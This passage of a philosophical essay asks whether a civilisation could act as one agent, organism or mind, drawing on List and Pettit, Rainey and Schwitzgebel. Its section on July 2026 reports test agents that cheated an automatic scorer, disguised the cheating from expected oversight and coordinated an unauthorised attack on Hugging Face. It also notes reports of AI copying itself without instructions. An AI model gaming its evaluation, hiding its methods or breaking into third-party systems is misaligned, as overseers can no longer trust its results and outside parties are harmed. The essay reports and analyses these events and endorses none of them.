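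Giving up anonymity means giving up equality, because some members count for more than others. In the extreme case, one member's views become the group's views. A milder version lets an authority step in only when the votes contradict one another, and gives the members a right of appeal. Company directors have a role like this, and shareholders can revolt against them. In a civilisation, a body that made the final decision on every question would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

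To avoid systematicity, the group can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The three blocs would then pause, even though two of them oppose pausing. If the premise about cost is included, they would pause even though all three oppose it, and it is unclear who would enforce the decision.

The members also have to agree on what counts as a premise. A bloc certain that a pause would be disastrous might reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises must be false. Voting on premises also rewards lying. Bloc B believes the risk is serious, but if it votes otherwise, the premise fails and bloc B gets the outcome it wants.

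The group could give up completeness and take a view only when support is very high. If it has k propositions to settle, requiring support of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that it never accepts a proposition along with its negation. In the example k is 3, so all three blocs would have to agree, and the civilisation would have no view on anything. If an assembly of 193 states had ten connected questions to settle, it would need 174 votes on each. List and Pettit think that a group run this way would usually be in "a state of suspended animation". AI development would carry on in the meantime, so having no view isn't neutral.

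List and Pettit find the last two options unattractive. A group without consistency would accept contradictions, while one without deductive closure would accept premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. They doubt that such irrational judgments could guide action. But a civilisation might live this way. It would sign declarations that the risk was serious, publish reports that a pause would reduce it, and carry on without pausing. It would look hypocritical from outside, even though every bloc in it was consistent.

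### Led in a circle

Preferences can go wrong even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose the three blocs rank three policies:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Pause | Common rules | Carry on |
| Bloc B | Common rules | Carry on | Pause |
| Bloc C | Carry on | Pause | Common rules |

Bloc C might rank the options this way because it thinks common rules would protect the companies already in the lead, whereas a pause would at least stop everyone.

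When the blocs vote on two policies at a time, common rules beat carrying on with the support of A and B, a pause beats common rules with the support of A and C, and carrying on beats a pause with the support of B and C. The civilisation therefore has no clear order of preference, even though each bloc does.

A mediator could exploit this. The civilisation starts by carrying on, and the mediator offers to arrange common rules if each bloc in favour pays a billion dollars. A and B pay. The mediator then offers a pause on the same terms, and A and C pay. Finally, the mediator offers to lift the pause, and B and C pay. The civilisation is back where it started, each bloc is two billion dollars poorer, and the mediator can make the same offers again.

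The cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the blocs vote between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A chairman who favoured carrying on would therefore start with a vote between common rules and a pause.

If three blocs ranked three policies at random, majority votes between the policies would form a cycle about 6 per cent of the time. The blocs can avoid going round in circles by refusing to reopen settled questions, but then the order of the votes permanently decides the outcome. A cycle is also a problem for Dennett's test, because the civilisation's supposed goals would not help an observer predict its next move. The observer would have to know who set the order of the votes.

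### Who "we" are

The theorem assumes a fixed list of members, but who counts as a member of a civilisation is disputed. Suppose bloc A consists of three countries, while B and C are one country each. If each country has a vote, the pause wins by three to two and the contradiction disappears. Weighting votes by population or computing power could change the result again. Membership is even harder to settle if AI systems count. If a company could run a million copies of its model within hours, it's not clear whether those copies should have a million votes or one.

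It is also unclear who speaks for a civilisation. Nobody can sign an agreement that binds the Earth in the way that officers can sign for a company. If a message arrived from another star, anybody with a powerful enough transmitter could reply in humanity's name. A practical test is whether the other members change what they do because a supposed representative has made a promise. If they do, they are treating the speaker as their representative.

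Voting can also leave a civilisation with a policy but no shared reason for it. Suppose the three blocs vote on the pause itself and reject it. Most members wouldn't accept any explanation for that decision, because a majority thinks the risk is serious and a majority thinks a pause would reduce it.

It would be even stranger to call the outcome a decision if there had been no vote. Several companies might each decide to speed up because the others were doing so, even though all of them would have preferred to go slower. Their separate decisions would produce a race that none of them had decided to have.

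Finally, people go from saying "humanity should" to saying "humanity will". "Humanity should pause" can be true even if humanity is not an agent, since it may mean that a world with a pause would be better. "Humanity will pause" is a forecast about what many governments and companies will do. To infer the second from the first, you have to assume that humanity is an agent and that it does what it should. The word "we" makes both assumptions easy to miss. Kurzweil's forecast about "our" intelligence has the same weakness.

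### Firms and states have the same problems

Firms and states face all of these difficulties too, and they still act. Shareholders come and go, citizens dispute who should belong, and cabinets adopt compromises that no minister would have chosen. List accepts that a group agent's members may disagree deeply about its aims. Such disagreement doesn't count against the group being an agent, as long as observers still need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

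Firms and states are a good reply to anyone who thinks a civilisation could never be an agent. They don't show that one would become an agent, because outside pressure helps keep firms and states consistent. A firm that promised the same goods to two customers would soon be taken to court, and a state that contradicted itself in its treaties would face complaints from its neighbours. This pushes firms towards keeping one set of accounts and states towards having one foreign policy. A civilisation that included everybody would have no outside customers, courts or neighbours unless it met another civilisation, so it would have to create all of that pressure internally.

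Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing between them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it has a little agency because it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton add that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

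On this view, the Earth may already be something of an agent on a few subjects. In 1987, states agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. This involved a shared goal, shared measurements and a correction when emissions were too high, and the Earth has nothing comparable for AI.

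The test can also mislead because agency comes in degrees. If a little agency is enough, civilisation is already one agent, because countries have acted together to protect the ozone layer, among other things. We learn very little about the future from saying so. The stronger claim, that civilisation will become as much of an agent as a company, is much more interesting but a long way from being true. Someone could easily argue for the weaker claim and then draw conclusions from the stronger one.

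### The AI agents of July 2026

An unusually well-recorded case shows how quickly AI agents can start to behave like a group. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

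These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of fooling the automatic scorer. Within hours they found a way to get the right answers by cheating. But they believed the scorer would read the record of how they got the answers and fail them, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up the check that worried the agents.

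The group passes Dennett's test fairly well for those few days. An observer who knew its goal and its mistaken belief could have predicted that it would keep working after it had the answers, that members would warn newcomers not to look at the answers, and that hundreds would switch projects when a promising source of information appeared. The shared mistake is especially good evidence because it is hard to explain without a shared picture of the world.

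A rival explanation is that the agents were so alike that they would have behaved similarly anyway. People in a street all put up umbrellas when it rains, but that doesn't make them a single agent. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that one internal model was the main one in the attack and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, which is less surprising if most of them were copies of the same model with the same problem.

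But similarity can't explain everything, because some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Several projects needed a volunteer to try something that would probably ruin its own task, so that the rest could learn from the result. Some agents looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, and it apparently decided to go ahead, which its own task would not have led it to do. The investigators couldn't confirm that it followed through.

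The group also had a division of labour. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, this second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated further. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the second agent. Agents marked projects with an "owner" and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to keep out of each other's way, though this sometimes failed and they came into conflict.

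So the group arguably had, at least in rudimentary form, the three things List requires: a shared store of findings, a shared goal, and a way of turning them into action. It also learned a little. When one agent announced a false pattern in the timing of some crashes, others soon refuted it.

It did much worse on List and Pettit's demand for consistent judgments. It had no general procedure for forming them. Each project's owner mostly made the decisions for it, which amounts to giving up anonymity on each of those questions. Nobody was responsible for making the decisions consistent with each other.

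An agent once considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data. It worried that this might be improper, so it asked the team for consent or a veto. One other agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a person outside the test, and the first agent dropped the idea. So the group could restrain a member on ethical grounds. But the agent that vetoed the email was probably taking part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which was surely worse. Since the group allowed that attack, it didn't have a coherent view of what was off limits.

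The agents were also free to stay out of the attack, and at least one recognised it as malicious and refused to join. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Activity then fell sharply. A company can usually survive the loss of its managers, but this group had little time to show whether it could replace its coordinators.

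The evidence has limits. Three people could not read nearly all the material, so AI models did much of the analysis, and Wijk and colleagues say these models are often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they note wherever anything important to their conclusions is missing.

### Whether a collective order emerged

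The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents created a new social entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board where they met. Nobody designed the Board, its projects and customs outlasted individual agents, it had different roles, and its members treated its demands as reasons to act. Grinbaum uses the term "self-transcendence" for this process, in which members produce an order through their dealings with one another that then seems to them to come from above.

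The evidence supports the main part of this, because you can't explain what two of the agents did without mentioning the group. The agent that delayed its sacrifice was responding to a promise and to an idea of the collective good, neither of which OpenAI had given it. The agent that dropped the email was responding to a veto, a custom the agents had set up among themselves.

It's less clear how much of the group's behaviour the Board's authority explains. An AI model classified why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one reason. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the collective. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined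 because they expected to find something useful, and only a minority joined because the group seemed to require it.

Grinbaum doesn't claim that the Board was a full agent. He places it above a statistical total but below a corporation, because its boundaries were porous, its membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. He compares its independence to that of a queue or a market. The comparisons are apt, but they show that this kind of independence implies little about unity. A queue forms without a designer, outlasts the people in it, and makes each newcomer go to the back, but it has no beliefs or plans. Likewise, an order can emerge among AI agents and bind them without turning them into one agent.

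The case is probably better evidence of how quickly AI agents can form a group than of how a civilisation would behave. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, and nobody had told them to organise. If AI systems can form groups this easily, some of the obstacles to collective agency may be lower for them than for people. Copies of one model could also often avoid the discursive dilemma because they tended to agree. But these agents had an unusually simple common goal and no rival owners. A civilisation in which competing companies and states ran different models for different purposes would be much more like the three blocs.

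Grinbaum also warns that people turn such events into stories with a single hero or villain. His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before they sin together. The logs contain thousands of small requests, replies and promises, but no such oath. Within days, journalists were writing about a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He fears that once people blame "the Board", they may look less closely at those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Saying "humanity built superintelligence" would be misleading in the same way if a handful of companies had built it and most people had never had a say.

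## Testing whether a civilisation is one organism

Biologists look at reproduction more than cooperation when they decide whether a group of living things has become a single organism. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together for a few days, but their group left no descendants.

### Societies as bodies

An older approach is to match the parts of a society to the parts of a body. In an 1860 essay, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer compared farms and factories to the organs that feed an animal, railways to its blood vessels, the telegraph to its nerves and Parliament to its brain. But because every member of a society can feel, while only part of an animal's body can, he thought that a society should serve its members and not the reverse.

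Twentieth-century writers extended the comparison to the whole planet. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a noosphere, a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth as the air does. In his account, its parts were human minds, which radio, television and early computers joined into something like a brain. Education passed on what these minds had learned, and machines did their physical work.

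The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used the same word for something more physical. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) explains that he saw all living things as parts of one system that gathers the Sun's energy and uses it to change the planet. He thought this process had always involved some collective thinking, even among microbes, but that it had little effect until people developed science and industry.

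In 1993 Gregory Stock described a planetary superorganism, or organism made of organisms, which he called Metaman. Its parts included machines, crops and livestock as well as people. Farms, mines and power stations fed it, trade moved materials around it, and telecommunications served as its nerves. The Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen concentrates on the nervous system. In his "global brain", people and computers process information for all of society, with nobody in charge. Web pages act as the brain cells, and links act as the connections between them.

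These comparisons describe real dependence between people, but almost any large working system would pass the same test. A cruise ship, which nobody thinks is an organism, burns fuel, pumps water through pipes, sends signals along cables and has a bridge where officers make decisions.

### What biologists require

An evolutionary individual is a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. For selection to work, the units must differ, the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring must resemble their parents. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions, as the biologist Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Colonies vary and produce new colonies that resemble them. The colony is therefore an evolutionary individual, as is each bee.

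John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called a few turning points in the history of life "major transitions". In most of them, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Other major transitions, such as the origin of language, changed how information passes from one generation to the next. Rainey distinguishes the two kinds because a new way of passing on information doesn't have to create a new individual. The internet could be as important as language without turning its users into one organism.

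The complex cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants, shows what creating a new individual involves. It began when one simple microbe came to live inside another. The guest's descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food. The two became one in roughly these steps:

1. Whenever the host divided, its daughter cells took guests with them, so a guest that killed its host usually died too.
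2. Most of the guest's genes disappeared or moved into the host's DNA. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. A mitochondrion can no longer live by itself, and very few complex cells can do without one.
3. Some conflict remained, because a mitochondrion that copied itself faster could spread within a cell even if it did less work. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from one parent only, which keeps rival lines apart. Rainey thinks that inheriting them from both parents would probably cause conflicts that harmed the offspring.

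Other transitions followed a similar course. According to *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), selection in major transitions favours division of labour and suppression of conflict, and the parts repeatedly become simpler.

It is harder to explain how a group begins to reproduce before it has evolved any way of doing so. Rainey proposes that its surroundings can at first carry out reproduction for it. He describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Researchers grew 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others into fresh wells, so each surviving community left two offspring.

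The green cells grew faster. If they had gained 10 per cent on the red cells in every round, a community that started with equal numbers would have had 28 green cells for each red one after 35 rounds. Green took over completely when the researchers chose the surviving communities at random. When they instead kept the communities closest to an equal mix, selection among communities overcame selection among cells, and mixed communities were still there after 35 rounds.

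The researchers had to supply the separate wells, the means of reproduction and the rule for which communities survived. Rainey expects the bacteria to eventually evolve ways of keeping the mix steady without help, for example by sticking together. The support in this case comes from mathematical models.

### Hives of people and pairs with machines

Rainey thinks human societies are very unlikely to become individuals the way beehives have. Societies differ, and one can replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. A government could in principle assign everyone to a group, forbid them to leave it or have children outside it, split the groups that did well and abolish the rest. It would have to enforce these rules for ever, because people would gain by breaking them. Groups could manage without enforcement if a single line did all the breeding and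 everybody else worked for it, but Rainey considers this horrific and almost impossible.

A partnership between a person and an AI seems much more feasible to Rainey. Suppose everyone carried a device whose AI learned from its owner, and the law required parents to copy its contents onto a device for each child. The pairs would differ, the differences could affect how many children people had, and children would inherit from both the person and the AI. He sees little difference in principle between this and the beginnings of the complex cell, except that people would not at first depend on their devices. He expects selection to make them dependent quite quickly.

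He considers the objection that people have always passed on tools, such as hammers, without merging with them. He replies that an AI can learn from its owner and respond at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

Selection on the pairs would still be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about a thousand years. AI companies replace their models far more often than once a generation. A company that sent the same update to every device would also erase many of the inherited differences that selection needs. Rainey accepts that outside influence on the devices would be hard to prevent, though he worries mainly that states or religious groups would use it to manipulate people.

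His scenario would produce billions of new individuals, each made of one person and one AI, and they would compete with one another as people do now. So even if it came true, it would not support the claim that a civilisation could become a single entity.

### AI that evolves by itself

Szathmáry has since considered whether AI itself could evolve, in a 2026 paper with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels that the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and the ones that spread best take over. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes their view that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without being clever.

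In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry objects that current AI evolves only as farm animals do. Developers produce variants, test them against criteria they set, keep the best and control the copying. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and have broken into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

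Boudry seems right about the present, since a system that can make an exact copy of itself has replication and heredity, but not yet the variation and selection that evolution also needs. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no agreed way to measure how close AI is to having all four. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication but accepts that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, so the dispute is mainly about timing.

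In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a new "major transition" in which evolvable AI would replace or at least dominate humans. Neither outcome would create a new individual by Rainey's standard. Replacement would leave AI in place of people, as grey squirrels took the place of red ones, and domination would leave at least two kinds of creature with separate interests. Someone who predicts that AI may bring a major evolutionary transition could therefore expect people and AI to merge or one to push out the other.

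Müller and his co-authors propose that people have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. This remedy would do more than the danger itself to bring AI closer to forming a single organism. If one authority controlled all copying, no AI could reproduce independently, much as a mitochondrion can't reproduce outside a cell.

### Which conditions civilisation meets

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) sort partnerships between people and AI by how closely the two are joined. In an instrumental hybrid, the AI is just a tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In a co-operative hybrid, such as a person working with a language model, each side could carry on alone, and the partnership lasts only while their goals overlap. In an integrated hybrid, such as a person with an advanced brain implant, perception and decisions are spread across both.

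Only an integrated hybrid looks much like a complex cell, but Solé and colleagues say a major transition would also need ways to suppress conflict and to pass on the combined system's traits as a whole. They see no guarantee that stable individuals would result. They point out that companies can copy, pause and restart AI systems without harming them, so an AI system's survival hardly depends on what it does. It also hardly depends on any one user. If someone who relies on a chatbot dies, the chatbot keeps serving everyone else, whereas a mitochondrion dies with its cell.

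Today's civilisation meets some of the conditions for an organism, but not the ones about reproduction:

| Condition | In the complex cell | Among people and AI today |
|---|---|---|
| The parts do different jobs | Mitochondria release energy, and the nucleus stores most of the genes | Met |
| The parts depend on one another | Neither can usually live alone | Partly met: AI needs people, but people could live without AI |
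| Something suppresses conflict | Mitochondria usually come from one parent | Partly met: laws restrain people within countries, but states and companies are still rivals |
| The parts reproduce only through the whole | Mitochondria divide only inside cells | Unmet: people have children, and companies copy their models, without any common control |
| The whole leaves offspring that resemble it | The cell divides | Unmet |
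| Wholes compete, so that selection can act on them | There are vast numbers of cells | Unmet |

Of the features that would make a civilisation one organism, general AI could most change people's dependence on machines. If AI ran the farms, hospitals and power stations and people forgot how to run them, they might need it as badly as a cell needs its mitochondria, but the civilisation would still have no offspring.

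### A planet without rivals

The main objection to calling a planet's civilisation an organism is that natural selection cannot act on a population of one. If Earth's civilisation were one of a thousand and found a better way to settle disputes, the civilisations that used it might leave more descendants, and the method would spread.

Biologists raised the same objection to James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the Earth habitable, for instance by steadying its temperature. Margulis did not claim that Gaia was an organism. In a passage that Frank and colleagues quote, she called it "less a single live entity than a huge set of interacting ecosystems".

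One reply is that selection can work through survival alone. In 2018 Timothy Lenton and colleagues argued that if life on a planet upsets its own environment, that state won't last long. Extinctions will follow, and life will reorganise until it reaches, by chance, an arrangement that lasts.

The same could happen to a civilisation. Suppose that an unstable way of running the world lasts 100 years on average and a stable one 10,000, and that the arrangement that follows each collapse has a one-in-ten chance of being stable. On average, nine unstable arrangements, lasting 900 years in all, would come before each stable one. The civilisation would then spend about 92 per cent of its time in stable arrangements, even though it had no rivals and no offspring.

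Selection for whatever lasts is much weaker than the kind of selection that built the complex cell. It can keep a good arrangement that turns up by chance, but it has no population in which to spread one improvement and then add another. It also stops working if a collapse kills everybody. And the arrangement that lasts may not be a unified one. Selection of this kind would favour three rival blocs that held one another in check for 10,000 years as much as a single world state that lasted as long.

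*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a computer model of units that never reproduce but alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. These changes can keep evolution going and, if strong enough, outweigh a competitor's greater ability to persist. This supports the idea that evolution doesn't always need offspring. But the model contains many units with competitors, so it doesn't show that selection could shape a civilisation that has none.

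Another reply is that a civilisation could reproduce by founding settlements. Ancient Greek cities did something similar. When Corinth founded Syracuse, the settlers took their dialect and gods with them. Settlements around other stars might resemble their founders even more closely, since they could start from exact digital copies, and distance would make it harder for settlements to mix afterwards. If every settlement founded a new one every 500 years, there would be about a million after 10,000 years, which is plenty for selection to act on.

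But in that case the settlement would be the organism, and the interstellar civilisation would be a population of organisms. The civilisation could be an individual only if it too had rivals and left offspring. So this reply makes the unity claim more plausible for a single settlement but less so for the whole civilisation. The reply also requires many generations of settlements, and Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights would allow hardly any.

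A third reply is that people don't have to wait for selection, because they can design institutions. Frank and colleagues point out that people have some awareness of the transition they are in, unlike the parts involved in earlier transitions. This is probably the best reply, since people do build complicated things that natural selection never produced. But people could design a civilisation that worked smoothly as a whole and still didn't reproduce. We would then need a different test from the one biologists use for organisms.

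### Intelligence on the scale of a planet

Frank and colleagues propose such a test. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates across a whole planet and forms part of how the planet's systems work. They divide a planet's history into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | When on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life exists but has little influence on the planet as a whole | Until about 2.5 billion years ago |
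| Mature biosphere | Life strongly affects the air, oceans and land, and may help keep conditions steady | From then until the industrial age |
| Immature technosphere | Technology changes the planet, mostly by accident | Today |
| Mature technosphere | A civilisation deliberately adjusts its technology so that it and the rest of life can last | Not yet |

To count as fully intelligent, a planet would have to meet five criteria:

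- Emergence: the whole has properties that its parts lack.
- Networks: information flows through systems that span the planet.
- Meaning: the information matters to whatever receives it. A change in oxygen can prompt a response from living things, but on a lifeless planet it is just chemistry.
- Adaptation: the parts interact to produce large patterns, which then change how the parts behave. The system also forms boundaries that respond to signals. An asteroid defence would be one, because it would react to dangerous objects and ignore the rest.
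- Self-maintenance: the system keeps producing what it needs in order to continue.

They think today's Earth shows the first four to some extent but fails on self-maintenance, because industrial civilisation is damaging the conditions it depends on. They therefore rate the Earth as less intelligent now than before industrialisation.

An earlier climate model that Frank helped to develop gives a rough measure of this failure:

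γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is emissions per person, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can bear. In effect, γ is the time the population takes to grow divided by the time its emissions take to overheat the planet. Suppose a full-sized population would warm the planet by 0.03°C a year and could bear 3°C of warming. It would reach that limit in 100 years. If the population took 200 years to grow, γ would be 2.

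When γ is above 1, the civilisation pushes the climate past its limit within a few generations and its population falls quickly. A mature technosphere would keep γ below 1. But the model is too simple for forecasting. In one run starting from 1850 conditions, serious human disruption of the climate doesn't begin until about 2800.

It is unclear who would manage the planet. Frank and colleagues call the treaty that protected the ozone layer only a "nascent" example of planetary intelligence, because separate governments made the decisions. But they also say a benevolent dictator who managed the whole planet well arguably wouldn't count, because the control would be local. They want the planet as a whole to make decisions without a central authority. They suggest that democracies can work somewhat like this, and that AI might help to run the feedback, but they don't describe an institution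 that would meet both requirements.

The criteria are also hard to apply, because Frank and colleagues give no way of measuring most of them. Their chart of how far each stage meets the criteria is only a sketch. They call today's technosphere "immature", though they think it could just as well destroy itself as mature.

They describe humanity as partway through a major transition, since people have already given up some of their individuality. By Rainey's standard it is not, because people still reproduce independently, which the ancestors of mitochondria and worker ants stopped doing. A planet whose people lived in two hundred separate states could meet all five of Frank and colleagues' criteria for planetary intelligence and keep its climate steady for a million years, but it would not be an organism.

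## Testing whether a civilisation has one mind

If people stopped having children tomorrow, they would still think and feel. A civilisation that fails the biologists' test for an organism could therefore still have a mind. People who expect this often say that something will "wake up", as Vinge said of computer networks and Kurzweil of the universe. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- The whole solves problems that none of its parts could solve.
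- The whole has a model of itself and uses it to decide what to do.
- The whole has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that civilisation. There is something it is like to be a person with toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a chair.

Problem-solving, a self-model and feeling can each occur without the others. When frost kills part of Brazil's coffee crop, prices rise and millions of people drink a little less. The market has shared out the shortage without a self-model. A laptop tracks its own temperature and slows down when it gets too hot, but few people think it feels hot. A newborn baby feels pain long before it can solve many problems or describe itself. So even if a global brain like Heylighen's solved problems brilliantly, we still wouldn't know whether it had a self-model or felt anything.

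In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List draws the most important distinction, between awareness and experience. Something is aware of a fact if it has the information and can access and report it. Researchers can test for awareness from outside, and groups pass easily. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a suspect. List's own university "sleeps" during the vacation, when the offices close and the email servers send automatic replies, and a scandal in the newspapers would wake it up.

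Experience is harder to test for because we can imagine, without contradiction, a being that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Solving problems and having a self-model both fall under awareness. A planet that managed its climate well and published accurate reports about itself would clearly be aware of a lot, but it might still feel nothing.

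### The case that the United States is conscious

The most elaborate argument that a large group could have experiences comes from Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism here means that people are conscious because the matter in them has the right organisation, with no need for a soul. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Rabbits are conscious, since their brains and bodies are a lot like ours.
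2. Aliens who evolved naturally and behaved like us would be conscious too, even if they were very different inside. To deny this would be mere prejudice in favour of Earth.
3. Some of these aliens could be scattered, or have animals as parts. Schwitzgebel imagines sea creatures whose brains are spread across a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light, and woolly visitors with ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. If they held conversations and enjoyed Shakespeare, a materialist should accept that they were conscious.
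4. If rabbits are conscious, a scattered being no cleverer than a rabbit could be conscious as well.
5. The United States, considered as one thing with people among its parts, is at least as sophisticated as a rabbit in the ways that materialists think matter.
6. So the United States is probably conscious, over and above its citizens.

Most of the dispute is about step 5. Schwitzgebel begins with the quantity of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. People spend most of their time looking at things that other people made or did. If one part in 300 of what they see counts as communication between people, the country has

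3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ / 300 = 10¹⁴ connections.

This comparison is very loose. By the same arithmetic, 300,000 people watching a parade would have as many connections as a mouse's brain, if each mouse neuron has as many connections as one of ours. Schwitzgebel accepts that an enormous computer download wouldn't be conscious, so he also argues that the United States uses its information to pursue goals. For example, its army goes round a mountain instead of crashing into it, its Census Bureau counts its parts, and its State Department tells other countries its positions.

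These are all examples of awareness. They are evidence of experience only if the right kind of awareness makes a brain conscious, as materialists tend to say. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the country is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a better criterion, or a reason to distrust theories that try to cover every possible mind.

Even if the argument works, it gives little support to the unity claim. The United States looks like a creature with a mind partly because it threatens, bargains with and fights other countries. Schwitzgebel suggests that humanity as a whole may not have such a rich range of behaviour. He also wonders whether Exxon-Mobil would be conscious if the United States were. The argument could therefore imply that thousands of overlapping groups have minds but humanity as a whole does not.

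### Which step the replies reject

Schwitzgebel discusses replies from several philosophers, some of whom wrote to him about the argument:

| Reply | What it rejects | Schwitzgebel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious, because the whole concept is confused | Step 1, and human consciousness too | Whatever people and rabbits have instead, the United States has it as well |
| Consciousness requires language | Step 1 | Dogs and babies would feel nothing, and countries do make statements |
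| Consciousness requires neurons or something like them (Ned Block and John Searle) | Step 2 | Nobody has said which feature of neurons matters |
| Nothing conscious has conscious parts (Hilary Putnam) | Step 3, if the insects are conscious | You would become unconscious if a tiny conscious creature took over the work of one of your neurons |
| Consciousness requires fast, synchronised signals (inferred from Andy Clark) | Step 5 | This would also exclude aliens who thought slowly |
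| A conscious being's representations can't depend on other minds (Fred Dretske) | Step 5 | The citizens are parts of the country, not outsiders |
| The country's abilities come mostly from individual people (David Chalmers, who does not endorse the reply) | Step 5 | Separate subsystems do much of the work in human brains too |

Daniel Dennett objects, on more practical grounds, that calling the United States conscious is misleading because it invites people to imagine something far too human. Schwitzgebel answers that we can be careful. An angry country can enforce an embargo, but we needn't suppose that its anger feels like human anger.

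Many people reject the idea that a civilisation could have one mind simply because it sounds absurd. List reports a study in which people readily said that groups had intentions but were much less willing to say that groups had feelings. Another study found that this intuition depends partly on culture, so it isn't a very good guide to whether a group has a mind.

The most careful reply is by Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, which rejects the assumption behind step 5 that the right organisation is always enough. On this view, a group lacks a conscious state, even if its organisation would normally produce one, when two conditions hold:

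- some of its parts can do their jobs only because they consciously think about the whole;
- without such parts, the whole would lose the organisation in question.

Americans vote, pay taxes and join the army partly because they have thoughts about the United States, and the country wouldn't work as it does without those thoughts. The insects in the woolly visitors' heads have no thoughts about the visitors, so Kammerer can accept that the visitors are conscious and deny that the United States is. The reason for the principle is that we shouldn't assume more minds than we need to explain behaviour. Nobody credits a puppet with a mind, because the puppeteer's mind already explains what the puppet does.

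In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) makes three objections to the principle. One is that it still allows consciousness in groups whose members don't think about the group. Schwitzgebel claims that some actual groups are conscious, and uses the United States only as the most plausible example.

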